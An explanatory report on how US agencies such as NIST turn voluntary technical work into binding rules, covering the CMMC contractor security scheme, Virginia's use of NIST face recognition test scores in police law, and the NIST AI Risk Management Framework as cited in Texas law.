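# Government science and AI regulation: how US agencies build guardrails before there are rules

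## Who does the science and who writes the rules

Agencies with no power to tell companies what to do carry out much of the US government's technical work on artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Energy Department's laboratories test AI models, study how people might misuse them and draft safeguards. Some safeguards are technical features of a product, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from answering certain questions. Others are draft practices that a government body asks developers to follow. People in the field call both kinds guardrails. Whether a guardrail becomes compulsory depends on Congress, state legislatures, regulators, and the offices that write government contracts and grants.

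A non-regulatory agency does research, testing or standards work and has no general power to impose duties on private parties. A binding rule is a requirement with legal force, whether in a statute, a regulation, an agency order, or the conditions of a contract or grant. Guidance recommends conduct without requiring it. A technical standard is an agreed specification or test method. It has no legal force by itself, but a law, rule or contract can make it compulsory for the parties covered.

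### Agencies on either side of the line

NIST, a Commerce Department agency founded in 1901, is the clearest example of a non-regulatory agency, and it describes itself as one. It maintains measurement standards, from atomic clocks to reference materials, and publishes technical documents on subjects such as computer security. It cannot fine a company for ignoring its advice. Its AI testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has had the initials CAISSI since autumn 2026.

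The Commerce Department also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls. A company that ships a controlled chip abroad without a BIS licence risks heavy penalties. CAISI and BIS answer to the same cabinet secretary, but developers have very different reasons to care about them, because BIS can stop a sale while CAISI's findings only provide information.

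The Department of Homeland Security also both regulates and advises. Its Transportation Security Administration can order airlines and pipeline operators to take security measures, and its Coast Guard regulates ships and ports. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) mostly advises, warning of software flaws and helping the operators of power grids and water systems. But CISA also issues binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and in 2022 Congress told it to write a regulation on reporting cyber incidents.

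The Energy Department is mainly on the scientific side. It owns 17 national laboratories and includes the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. It has some regulatory powers, such as setting efficiency standards for household appliances and controlling transfers of nuclear technology to other countries, but none of them covers AI models in general.

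Congress has not created a general regulator for AI. Existing regulators handle AI within their own fields, as the Food and Drug Administration does with software in medical devices. Some of them, including the Federal Trade Commission, are independent regulatory agencies, which Congress placed outside the cabinet departments to reduce the president's control over them.

### Why Congress separated the tasks

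Two laws from the 1970s show why Congress separated science from rulemaking, and some of the drawbacks. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 divided responsibility for workplace safety between two new agencies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in the Labor Department, writes rules and inspects workplaces. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), in the health department, does research and recommends limits on exposure to hazards such as chemicals and dust. NIOSH's scientists can assess how dangerous a solvent is without deciding whether employers can afford a lower limit, which is OSHA's job.

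The drawback is that a recommendation can go unadopted indefinitely. In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up by revising its limits for hundreds of substances in a single regulation, drawing on recommendations from NIOSH and from a private association of industrial hygienists. A federal appeals court threw the regulation out in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, substance by substance, that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that industry could meet the new limit. OSHA went back to its old limits, most of which date from the early 1970s. NIOSH's science had not changed, but OSHA had failed at the legal and economic work that a research body never has to do.

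In the nuclear case, critics worried about a conflict of interest because the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors. They doubted that it could be strict with an industry it was trying to build up. The Commission first separated the two roles internally, dividing its work between a general manager and a director of regulation in 1961 and moving the two sides to different sites in 1963. In 1973 it asked for the roles to be separated by law.

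President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. According to the Department of Energy's history of the period, the act abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and split its work between two new agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, run by five commissioners, took over licensing. The Energy Research and Development Administration, run by a single administrator, took over research, along with the old commission's technical staff and laboratories. Both agencies opened on January 19, 1975, and the research agency merged into the new Department of Energy on October 1, 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). This is why the laboratories that now study whether AI could help someone build a nuclear weapon belong to a department that does not license commercial reactors.

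The nuclear remedy of separating promotion from regulation fits AI only in part. NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness, so the agency that measures AI models must also help the industry that makes them. This conflict is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's was, since NIST can neither approve nor forbid a product. It would become sharper if Congress required products to pass NIST's tests before they could be sold. A practical argument for keeping NIST out of regulation is that companies may show unfinished products more readily to scientists who cannot punish them.

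### How a technical document gains legal force

The most direct way to make a technical document or test binding is to cite it in a statute. Federal information security law goes further and makes a whole class of documents binding before they are written. NIST drafts minimum security standards for the government's own computers, the Secretary of Commerce approves them, and federal agencies must then comply.

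An agency can write a regulation through notice-and-comment rulemaking where a statute gives it power over the subject. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, takes comments from anyone, answers the significant ones and issues a final text, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect. A court can strike down the regulation if the agency exceeded its powers or disregarded the evidence, as happened to OSHA in 1992. The procedure can take years, which is one reason officials look for quicker routes.

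An agency can make an outside technical document binding by citing it in a regulation, without reprinting it. This is called incorporation by reference. The Director of the Federal Register must approve it, and the document must be reasonably available to the public. NIST keeps a database of these citations. One record, NIST's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), lists a Pentagon regulation that incorporates SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The approval covers a single edition, so when NIST revises a document, the older edition remains the law until the agency amends its regulation.

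Agencies can also set requirements through contracts and grants, though these bind only those who take federal money. A contract can require a supplier to follow a NIST document. A supplier that fails to comply faces the usual remedies of contract law, and one that knowingly makes a false claim about its compliance can also be sued under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss. Grants can set similar conditions for universities and research institutes. Since 1976, for example, the National Institutes of Health have required the institutions they fund to follow their safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research.

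A safe harbour is a legal provision that protects, or gives a defence to, those who follow a named standard or framework, without requiring anyone to follow it. Under a safe harbour that Ohio passed in 2018, a business that suffers a data breach can defend itself in court by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to one of several recognised frameworks, including NIST's.

Last, an agency with emergency or security powers can issue an order. A ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. Within weeks, and without public comment, the Transportation Security Administration directed pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA and to check their practices against its pipeline security guidelines, which until then had been voluntary. Acting this quickly leaves nobody outside the agency a chance to test its evidence before the duty begins. An executive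 order from the president, by contrast, directs federal agencies in how to use the powers they already have, and by itself it generally puts no duty on a private company.

### The preference for outside standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which became law in March 1996, limits agencies' choice of documents to make binding. It tells them to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies. These are mostly private organisations, such as ASTM International, where committees of manufacturers, users and officials agree on a text. An agency may write its own standard if the outside one would conflict with the law or be impractical, but must then explain its choice to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies. Under the act, NIST coordinates the standards work of federal, state and local government with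 that of the private sector, according to its *About Us* page.

Under OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, a consensus body should be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow due process and hear appeals. The preference for consensus standards applies when an agency buys things as well as when it regulates, but it does not require any agency to regulate.

The policy of adopting consensus standards saves the government money on writing its own specifications, and it spares companies from meeting one standard for federal customers and another for everyone else. It also favours firms that can afford to send engineers to years of committee meetings, and it gives agencies little to adopt in a young field where the committees are still at work. A NIST special publication does not qualify as a consensus standard, because NIST's staff write it and the outsiders who comment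 on drafts have no vote. NIST's publications have still become the usual reference in computer security, where federal policy already relies on them. Much has to happen between publication and enforcement, as the history of one of them, SP 800-171, shows.

### SP 800-171: from catalogue to contract to certificate

In November 2010 President Barack Obama ordered a uniform system for controlled unclassified information, which is material that is not secret but is protected by law or policy, such as the engineering drawings for a weapon part. Until then the executive branch had used more than 100 different markings for it, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the regulation that set up the certification scheme. Much of this information sits on contractors' own networks. In June 2015 NIST published SP 800-171, a catalogue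 of security requirements for such private systems. The edition now in use has 110 requirements, but the publication did not by itself oblige any company to meet them.

Two months later, the Pentagon amended a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, to require suppliers to implement the catalogue. (DFARS is the Defense Department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules.) It later gave them until the end of 2017 to comply. The clause also requires contractors to pass the same duties down to any subcontractor that handles the information.

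Checking was the weak point, because each company wrote its own security plan and, under a later clause, scored itself out of 110 and entered the score in a government database. By October 2024 the Pentagon's own assessors had examined 357 entities, compared with the 8,350 medium and large firms that the department expected to need an outside assessment.

In 2019 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification to move away from this reliance on the supplier's word. An interim rule followed in September 2020 and drew about 750 comments. The department then reviewed the design and in November 2021 announced a simpler one, with three levels instead of five. Level 1 covers basic contract information and has 15 elementary requirements. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and has all 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Level 3, for certain more sensitive work, adds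 a government assessment. A company could win a contract with a Level 2 score of 80 percent if it closed the permitted gaps within 180 days.

Two regulations gave this design legal force. The first, which the Pentagon proposed in December 2023 and completed in October 2024, set up the programme. The second, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), put the requirement into contracts from November 10, 2025, more than ten years after NIST published the catalogue. The draft of the second regulation would have made contractors notify the government within 72 hours of any lapse in information security. After several public commenters complained that it was unclear what counted as a lapse, the department deleted that duty and relied on the incident reports that the older clause already required.

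On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon then suspended Phase 2 of the rollout, which was due to begin on November 10. Phase 1 required only self-assessments, but Phase 2 would have required many Level 2 firms to pass an inspection by an accredited private assessor. In *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), from the Department of War (the Defense Department's second name since September 2025), chief information officer Kirsten Davies blamed prohibitive costs for small businesses and said there were too few assessors to do the work in time. At a House hearing on November 18, covered in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the head of a five-person company said a Level 2 assessment, including preparation and repairs, would cost it just under $200,000.

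The Department of War's *About CMMC* page states that contractors must still protect information under the 2015 clause during the CMMC pause, and that the department will enforce SP 800-171 through self-assessments and selected government-led ones. The science and the contract term therefore remain in place, but the independent check on them is missing. A task force has since outlined short- and medium-term fixes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the suspension was still in place at the November hearing.

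CMMC still tests companies against Revision 2 of SP 800-171, although NIST issued Revision 3 in 2024. In June 2026 the council that writes the government-wide purchasing rules proposed to require Revision 3 of every contractor that handles controlled information, according to the National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026). If that rule becomes final before the Pentagon updates its own, a defence supplier could have to satisfy both revisions.

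### Does the path extend to AI?

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI systems the department acquires. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), directs the Secretary to draw on the NIST 800 series as far as feasible and to build the framework as an extension of existing schemes, including CMMC. The Secretary must then amend the purchasing rules, or take similar action, to make contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department comply. The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the section the same way in *CMMC for AI?* (2026).

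The protected material includes source code, training data and model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief would most want to copy them. The strictest tier, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of this protection against how much it would slow AI development.

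Section 1513 deals with security, chiefly against theft, tampering and poisoned data. It does not cover whether a model gives dangerous answers or behaves as its makers intend. Section 1533 comes closer to covering those questions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), it creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including their performance, testing and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles. Both sections concern the department's own AI and its suppliers, so a developer with no defence business has no obligations under either.

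Section 1513 also sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by June 2026. No framework appears to have been published by early December, and the scheme it is supposed to extend has been on hold since July. The Pentagon will also have to decide whether an exemption in the CMMC contract clause carries over to the framework. The clause exempts purchases made up solely of commercial off-the-shelf products, and a subscription to a widely sold AI model might well count as such a product.

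Civilian purchasing has moved faster. On September 28, 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a clause on large language models that took effect on October 19. It covers the handling of government data, notice of incidents and changes to the model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that the clause uses an appendix of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to define which activities bring a subcontractor under it. Contractors do not have to follow the whole framework, but part of it now helps determine who has legal duties.

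### The 2023 executive order

Many of the federal projects on AI safeguards trace back to Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order called for standardised evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and for red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker to find weaknesses. It singled out "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. For the scientific and technical work, the Energy Department was to build tests for nuclear and other dangers, NIST was to write evaluation guidelines, Homeland Security was to advise operators of critical infrastructure, and the White House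 science office was to draw up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Commerce was also to require reports from the developers of the most powerful models. The order's definition of "agency" left out the independent regulatory agencies, so its instructions did not bind bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which had their own enforcement powers. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Its instructions and deadlines lapsed at once, and each agency could continue only the work that its own statutes, budget and new leadership still supported.

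## Face recognition: a federal test score written into state law

In April 2022, eighteen months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Virginia made a NIST test of AI software part of its law on police use of face recognition. Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. NIST had tested such software for years and published each product's error rates, but it left buyers to decide how many errors were acceptable. Virginia's law required at least 98 percent accuracy.

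### How NIST runs the test

The first Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) took place in 2000. NIST has since split the programme in two, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers software that identifies people, and a separate evaluation covers other kinds of face analysis. Virginia's law uses the old name, FRVT.

Taking part in NIST's face recognition test is voluntary. A developer sends NIST a compiled program, whose inner workings NIST cannot see. NIST runs it on government photographs the developer has never seen, so the developer cannot tune the program to the answers. NIST regularly updates the results and lists them beside the developers' names (NIST 2020). *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka 2018) used 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people.

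Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The system declares a match when the score reaches a threshold the operator has set. A false match occurs when the system matches photos of two different people. A false non-match, or miss, occurs when it fails to match two photos of the same person. The true positive rate is the share of same-person comparisons that the system gets right, so a miss rate of 2 percent is a true positive rate of 98 percent.

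Suppose a tester has 1,000 pairs of photos that each show one person and 100,000 pairs that each show two different people. With the threshold at 0.80, the software misses 5 of the same-person pairs and wrongly matches 100 of the others, so its true positive rate is 99.5 percent and its false match rate is one in 1,000. When the tester raises the threshold to 0.90, the same software misses 20 same-person pairs and wrongly matches one of the others, so its true positive rate is 98 percent and its false match rate is one in 100,000. With the threshold at zero, it would match every pair, which would make its true positive rate 100 percent but its results useless.

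These figures describe one-to-one comparison, as when a phone checks its owner's face. Police usually run one-to-many searches, in which the software compares one photo with a whole database. In a search, a false positive is a stranger returned as a match. Searches are harder because every extra person in the database is another chance of a false match. At a rate of one false match per 100,000 comparisons, a program that compared a photo separately with each of a million strangers would return about ten of them.

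### Differences by race, sex and age

In December 2019 NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of whether error rates differ between groups of people. NIST ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, photos from applications for immigration benefits, visa photos, and photos of travellers taken at the border. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other sets the researchers used country of birth instead, limiting the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

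False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the application photos, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. On the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians, and higher than average for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false positives than men, though this gap was smaller than the gap between races. The elderly and children had more than middle-aged adults.

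These gaps matter because nearly all operators use one threshold for everybody. If the software gives higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group, more of those pairs exceed the threshold and count as matches. A threshold that allows one false match in 100,000 for one group could allow one in 1,000 for another.

Miss rates varied much less, usually by a factor of less than 3. On mugshots, white and African American people had the lowest miss rates. On the lower-quality border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher miss rates. Grother and colleagues attribute this reversal to image quality, since police take mugshots with a standard set-up designed to work for all races.

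The pattern of false positives had two exceptions. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photos matters, although NIST could not see how any developer had trained its software. Some highly accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. A buyer could therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing the right algorithm.

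The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, argued that the study confirmed that the technology worked far better across racial groups than earlier reports had claimed, and that commentators had drawn misleading conclusions from it. It had a point about the earlier reports, since Grother and colleagues note that two widely cited studies had tested software that guesses a person's sex, not software that recognises faces. Two error rates can also differ a hundredfold and both be small. But in a search of millions of faces, even small error rates produce many wrong candidates, and people in some groups would bear more of the resulting suspicion.

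### Scores in 2026

The best algorithms now miss very few people in good photographs. The table gives miss rates from the one-to-one test of September 2026, as reported in Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026). Differences between demographic groups persist, as the title indicates.

| Photos compared | Best miss rate | Other leading algorithms |
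|---|---|---|
| Visa with visa | 0.06% | 0.08% to 0.13% |
| Visa with border | 0.14% | 0.15% |
| Border with border | 0.16% | 0.22% to 0.30% |
| Mugshot with mugshot | 0.20% | 0.21% |
| Kiosk with border | 0.53% | 3.7% to 4% |

The mugshot figures apply at a false match rate of one in 100,000, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*. The leaders' error rates on mugshots are about a tenth of what a 98 percent requirement allows, but most of them would fail that requirement on photos from kiosks.

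A single product can score above and below the threshold, depending on the type of photo. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports one-to-many results for the newest algorithm from Idemia, a large supplier to governments. The algorithm missed 0.55 percent of people in webcam photos, 4.74 percent in kiosk photos and 7.50 percent in profile views. For mugshots in a database of 12 million, the article gives one miss rate of 1.11 percent, with false positives held to 0.1 percent, and another of 0.05 percent, with no false positive rate given. Both may be correct, but a buyer who sees only the second cannot judge it without the false positive rate.

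### Virginia's 98 percent

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. The 2022 act instead allowed its use under certain conditions. The act's sponsor, State Senator Scott Surovell, a defence lawyer, told VPM News that Virginia previously had "zero standards" for the technology. Biometric Update, citing the Virginia Mercury, reported that six lobbyists hired by Clearview AI helped drive the change. Clearview built its database by collecting face images from the internet, largely from social media.

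The act put the state's purchasing office, the Division of Purchases and Supply, in charge of approving products, and the office may approve only software that NIST has evaluated. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* requires the algorithm to have shown "an accuracy score of at least 98 percent true positives" on at least one relevant NIST dataset and "minimal performance variations across demographics" of race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Vendors had to supply new NIST benchmarks every year. Virginia was the first state to require a NIST evaluation for police face recognition, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022).

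Besides the score requirement, the legislators listed 14 permitted uses, such as identifying a suspect or a missing person, and barred police from tracking people in public in real time. Police could not cite a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, but a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence. An operator who ran a search for an unlisted purpose committed a misdemeanour.

Other governments have written such requirements differently. Washington State's 2020 law requires vendors to open their software to independent tests of accuracy across different groups, but it doesn't specify a score. The 2025 edition of NIST's digital identity guidelines, which federal agencies follow when they check who is logging in to an online service, caps false matches at one in 10,000, while Virginia's statute has no such cap.

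### What the score leaves out

The most serious gap is the lack of a limit on false positives, because a lower threshold always raises the true positive rate. Virginia's purchasing office had to decide which NIST figure to use. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) heads its list of approved algorithms with the notation "R=1, T=0". In NIST's reports, this means the threshold is zero and the score measures how often the right person comes first in the results. This score is useful to a detective whose suspect is in the database, but if the suspect is absent, the search still returns a list of strangers. Grother and colleagues put the false positive rate in this mode at 100 percent.

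They also explain why police might accept that. In an investigation, the software only proposes candidates, and a human examiner decides. Differences between groups in the algorithm's false positives then don't matter, because the examiner gets a full list either way. The examiner becomes the weak point, and some of the studies that Grother and colleagues cite found that people match faces poorly, while others found that their performance is uneven. In its directive to police, the state acknowledges that fair outcomes also depend on trained examiners and sound investigative practice.

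*Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, an article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, criticised the act for requiring 98 percent on only one NIST dataset and warned of disproportionate effects on people of colour. The purchasing office's later directive required 98 percent on five of the one-to-one datasets or three of the one-to-many datasets. This is a better safeguard, but those datasets consist mainly of mugshots, visa photos and border pictures, while a detective often starts with a still from a shop's security camera. In 2017 NIST ran a separate test on video of people who were not posing for the camera, and accuracy fell sharply where the camera was poorly positioned or the lighting was poor.

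In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who was innocent, for stealing watches after a face recognition search on a poor still from the shop's security video returned his driving licence photo. The Michigan State Police had run the search on a DataWorks Plus system with algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing, both of which had taken part in NIST's tests. One arrest doesn't show how often this happens. But a weak image and careless police work harmed Williams, and a score on mugshots doesn't measure how well an algorithm handles weak images or how carefully police use its results.

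The act did not define "minimal" variation, and the directive gives no figure for it. Some readers took the requirement to be stricter than it was. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a summary for police and prosecutors, describes the threshold as 98 percent "across all demographic groups". The code applies the 98 percent threshold to a dataset and requires only "minimal" variation across the groups.

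The test also keeps changing. Virginia's act named a continuing test, whereas federal regulations cite a single edition. NIST could therefore change which products qualified in Virginia, without any vote there, by adding a harder dataset or dropping an easy one. *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NIST began requiring newcomers to reach a minimum accuracy in the one-to-one test before they can enter the one-to-many test. The change came too late to affect Virginia, but under a similar law a new vendor would have to meet that requirement too.

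The products change as well. One developer, Paravision, is on its 23rd submission to the one-to-one test. The Virginia State Police reported in 2022 that its supplier updated the algorithm automatically during routine maintenance, so the version in use could differ from the version NIST had scored. The directive deals with this by telling police to confirm with the vendor that they are running the approved algorithm. Grother and colleagues at NIST go further, saying that owners should know their algorithm and will usually learn more by testing it on their own operational images.

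### Homeland Security's trials with volunteers

The Department of Homeland Security tests more of the face recognition process than NIST does. Since 2018 its Science and Technology Directorate has run Biometric Technology Rallies at a test site in Maryland. Volunteers walk through a mock checkpoint, a commercial camera system photographs them, and matching software tries to identify them. The directorate records how long each person takes, whether the camera obtains a usable photo, whether the match is correct and how satisfied the volunteers are. NIST's test starts with photos already on file, so it cannot count the people a camera failed to capture.

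The 2020 rally tested combinations of six camera systems and 13 matching algorithms on 582 volunteers, with and without face masks. Without masks, the median combination identified about 93 percent of people and the best close to 100 percent. With masks, the median fell to about 77 percent and the best to 96 percent. Even for cooperating volunteers without masks, the median was well below the scores that leading algorithms get on NIST's mugshots, partly because of the cameras.

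The cameras also affect fairness. In data from the first rally, which covered 363 volunteers and eleven systems, the directorate's researchers found that people with darker skin had longer transactions and lower similarity scores. The effect varied greatly between camera systems. A legally required NIST score for the algorithm would not reveal this problem, since the purchaser may pair a good algorithm with a bad camera.

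The rallies use a few hundred volunteers, too few to measure a false match rate of one in 100,000 for each group, so that requires NIST's millions of photos. The volunteers also know they are in a test and look at the camera, unlike a suspect in a shop. The results are not binding on vendors, although the department can use them when it buys equipment for airports and borders.

### Four years of the Virginia rule

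Virginia's legislators ordered the state's Department of Criminal Justice Services to report by November 2025 on how police were using facial recognition and how accurate it was across groups. The department had no data to analyse because no police force had reported any use in 2023 or 2024, according to its *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). The state police had a system from DataWorks Plus, the supplier in the Detroit case, but reported no searches and gave it up in March 2024.

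The department then surveyed local and campus forces and received 154 usable replies. Three forces said they had used face recognition. Two had withheld their reports to protect ongoing investigations, as the law allowed, and the third had not known it had to report. Most of the others had never considered the technology, mainly because they lacked money or staff or had not thought of it. Only a few cited the state's policy and reporting requirements. One force called the requirements "a moving target" and said it would not spend public money while the legislature might change them again.

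The 2022 act expired on July 1, 2026, and the 98 percent requirement lapsed with it. The 2021 wording again applies to local and campus police, who may not buy or use face recognition until a new statute expressly permits it. The section that applied the NIST requirement to the state police was new in the 2022 act, so no earlier version replaced it.

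## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: voluntary guidance taken up by states and regulators

NIST's best-known publication on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, describes how an organisation can look for harm its AI systems might do and decide how to deal with it. Virginia could write a NIST test into its law because the test produced a number, but the framework has no scores or pass mark. Legislators in Texas and Colorado still cited it, and the US Treasury has published a version for banks.

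### How NIST wrote the framework

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, enacted on January 1, 2021. The relevant provision, 15 U.S.C. § 278h-1, gave NIST two years to work with other public and private organisations to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST had to define terms such as safety, privacy, fairness and bias, draw on consensus standards and industry practice, and avoid requiring any particular product.

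NIST began work on the framework in 2021 with a public request for information, followed by a concept paper, two full drafts and three workshops. The second draft came out in August 2022 and was open for comment until September 29 (Mitchell, 2022, *NIST releases latest draft of risk management framework for artificial intelligence*). NIST published version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, about three weeks after the two-year deadline. Companies and campaign groups had three chances to object to the text in writing before it became final.

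### The four functions, applied to a lender

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. These break down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short statement of a result the organisation should achieve. A non-bank online lender that wants software to predict which applicants will repay a personal loan could apply them as follows.

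Govern applies to the whole company. The lender makes an executive responsible for decisions about AI risk, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, trains its staff and works out which laws apply, in this case mainly the fair lending laws. It also plans how to retire a model safely and, if it buys the software from a vendor, what to do if the vendor's product fails.

The Map function covers this particular model and its setting. Staff write down what the model is for, who will use it, whom it could hurt and the limits of its knowledge. For example, a model trained mostly on loans to homeowners may make poor predictions about renters. Staff also estimate how much its mistakes could harm people wrongly refused loans and the lender when borrowers default. By the end of this stage, the lender should know enough to make an initial decision about whether to build or buy the model.

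Measure is the testing stage. The lender, with help from people who did not build the model, tries it in conditions close to real use and records how accurate, secure and fair it is and whether staff can explain its refusals. Suppose the testers run the model on 1,000 past borrowers from each of two ethnic groups, all of whom repaid their loans, and find that it would have refused 60 people in one group and 110 in the other.

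In the Manage function, the lender acts on that finding. It could retrain the model, relax the cut-off for everybody and accept more defaults, send borderline cases to a human, or abandon the project. It could also keep the model as it is and document the remaining risk. Once the model is running, the lender monitors it, lets applicants appeal, and keeps the means to switch the model off.

NIST doesn't say whether a gap between 60 and 110 is acceptable. Its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear, so each organisation sets its own within legal limits. Two lenders with identical test results could therefore make opposite decisions and both follow the framework. NIST's firmest advice is that development and deployment should stop when the risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring, until the organisation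 can manage it. In most cases the organisation itself judges whether a risk is unacceptable.

In 2023 NIST also had no evidence that the framework makes AI systems safer. It left measuring the framework's effects to future work and encouraged users to evaluate their own results.

### The generative AI profile

A profile adapts the framework to one sector or technology. Executive Order 14110 directed NIST to write one for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content, and NIST published it on July 26, 2024. It lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions for managing them. The table summarises the risks in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024).

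| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Weapons information | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that the system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal information |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the heavy use of computing power |
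| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, uneven performance between groups or languages, and outputs that become too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Users who trust the system too much, avoid it without good reason or become attached to it |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including disinformation campaigns |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on the AI system itself |
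| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent |
| Value chain | Components or data from suppliers that nobody has properly checked |

NIST limited the profile's list to risks supported by evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from future systems. This keeps the profile grounded but also means it can become outdated. On biological weapons, NIST relied on studies in which language models gave little more help than a search engine. Those models are now more than two years old, and the July 2024 edition is still the current one.

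President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which ended the instruction to NIST but did not withdraw the profile. Five months later, Texas wrote the profile into state law.

### Texas: a defence for companies that find their own violations

Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Legislators had cut back a December 2024 bill that would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems extensively, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*. For private companies, the act is mainly a short list of prohibitions that depend on intent. For example, a company may not deploy AI to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone do not prove that it intended to. So the lender's 60 and 110 refusals would not by themselves violate the act.

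Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, with further daily penalties if the violation continues.

Under section 552.105 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), a defendant escapes liability if it discovers the violation through feedback, through testing such as red-teaming, by following state agency guidelines, or through an internal review. For the internal review route only, the defendant must also substantially comply with "the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework.

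Lawyers disagree about whether substantial compliance with NIST's guidance is a separate defence under Texas's AI law. DLA Piper (2025) presents it as one, which would protect a company however the violation came to light. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats the defence as covering only violations that a company discovers itself. The wording favours the narrower reading, because the statute attaches the NIST condition to the internal review and makes all four routes to the defence depend on the defendant discovering the violation.

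If that reading is right, following NIST's advice protects a company less than the phrase "safe harbour" suggests. The defence would cover a company that finds a violation by red-teaming, even if nobody there has read the profile, but not one that follows the profile carefully and first learns of its violation from the attorney general.

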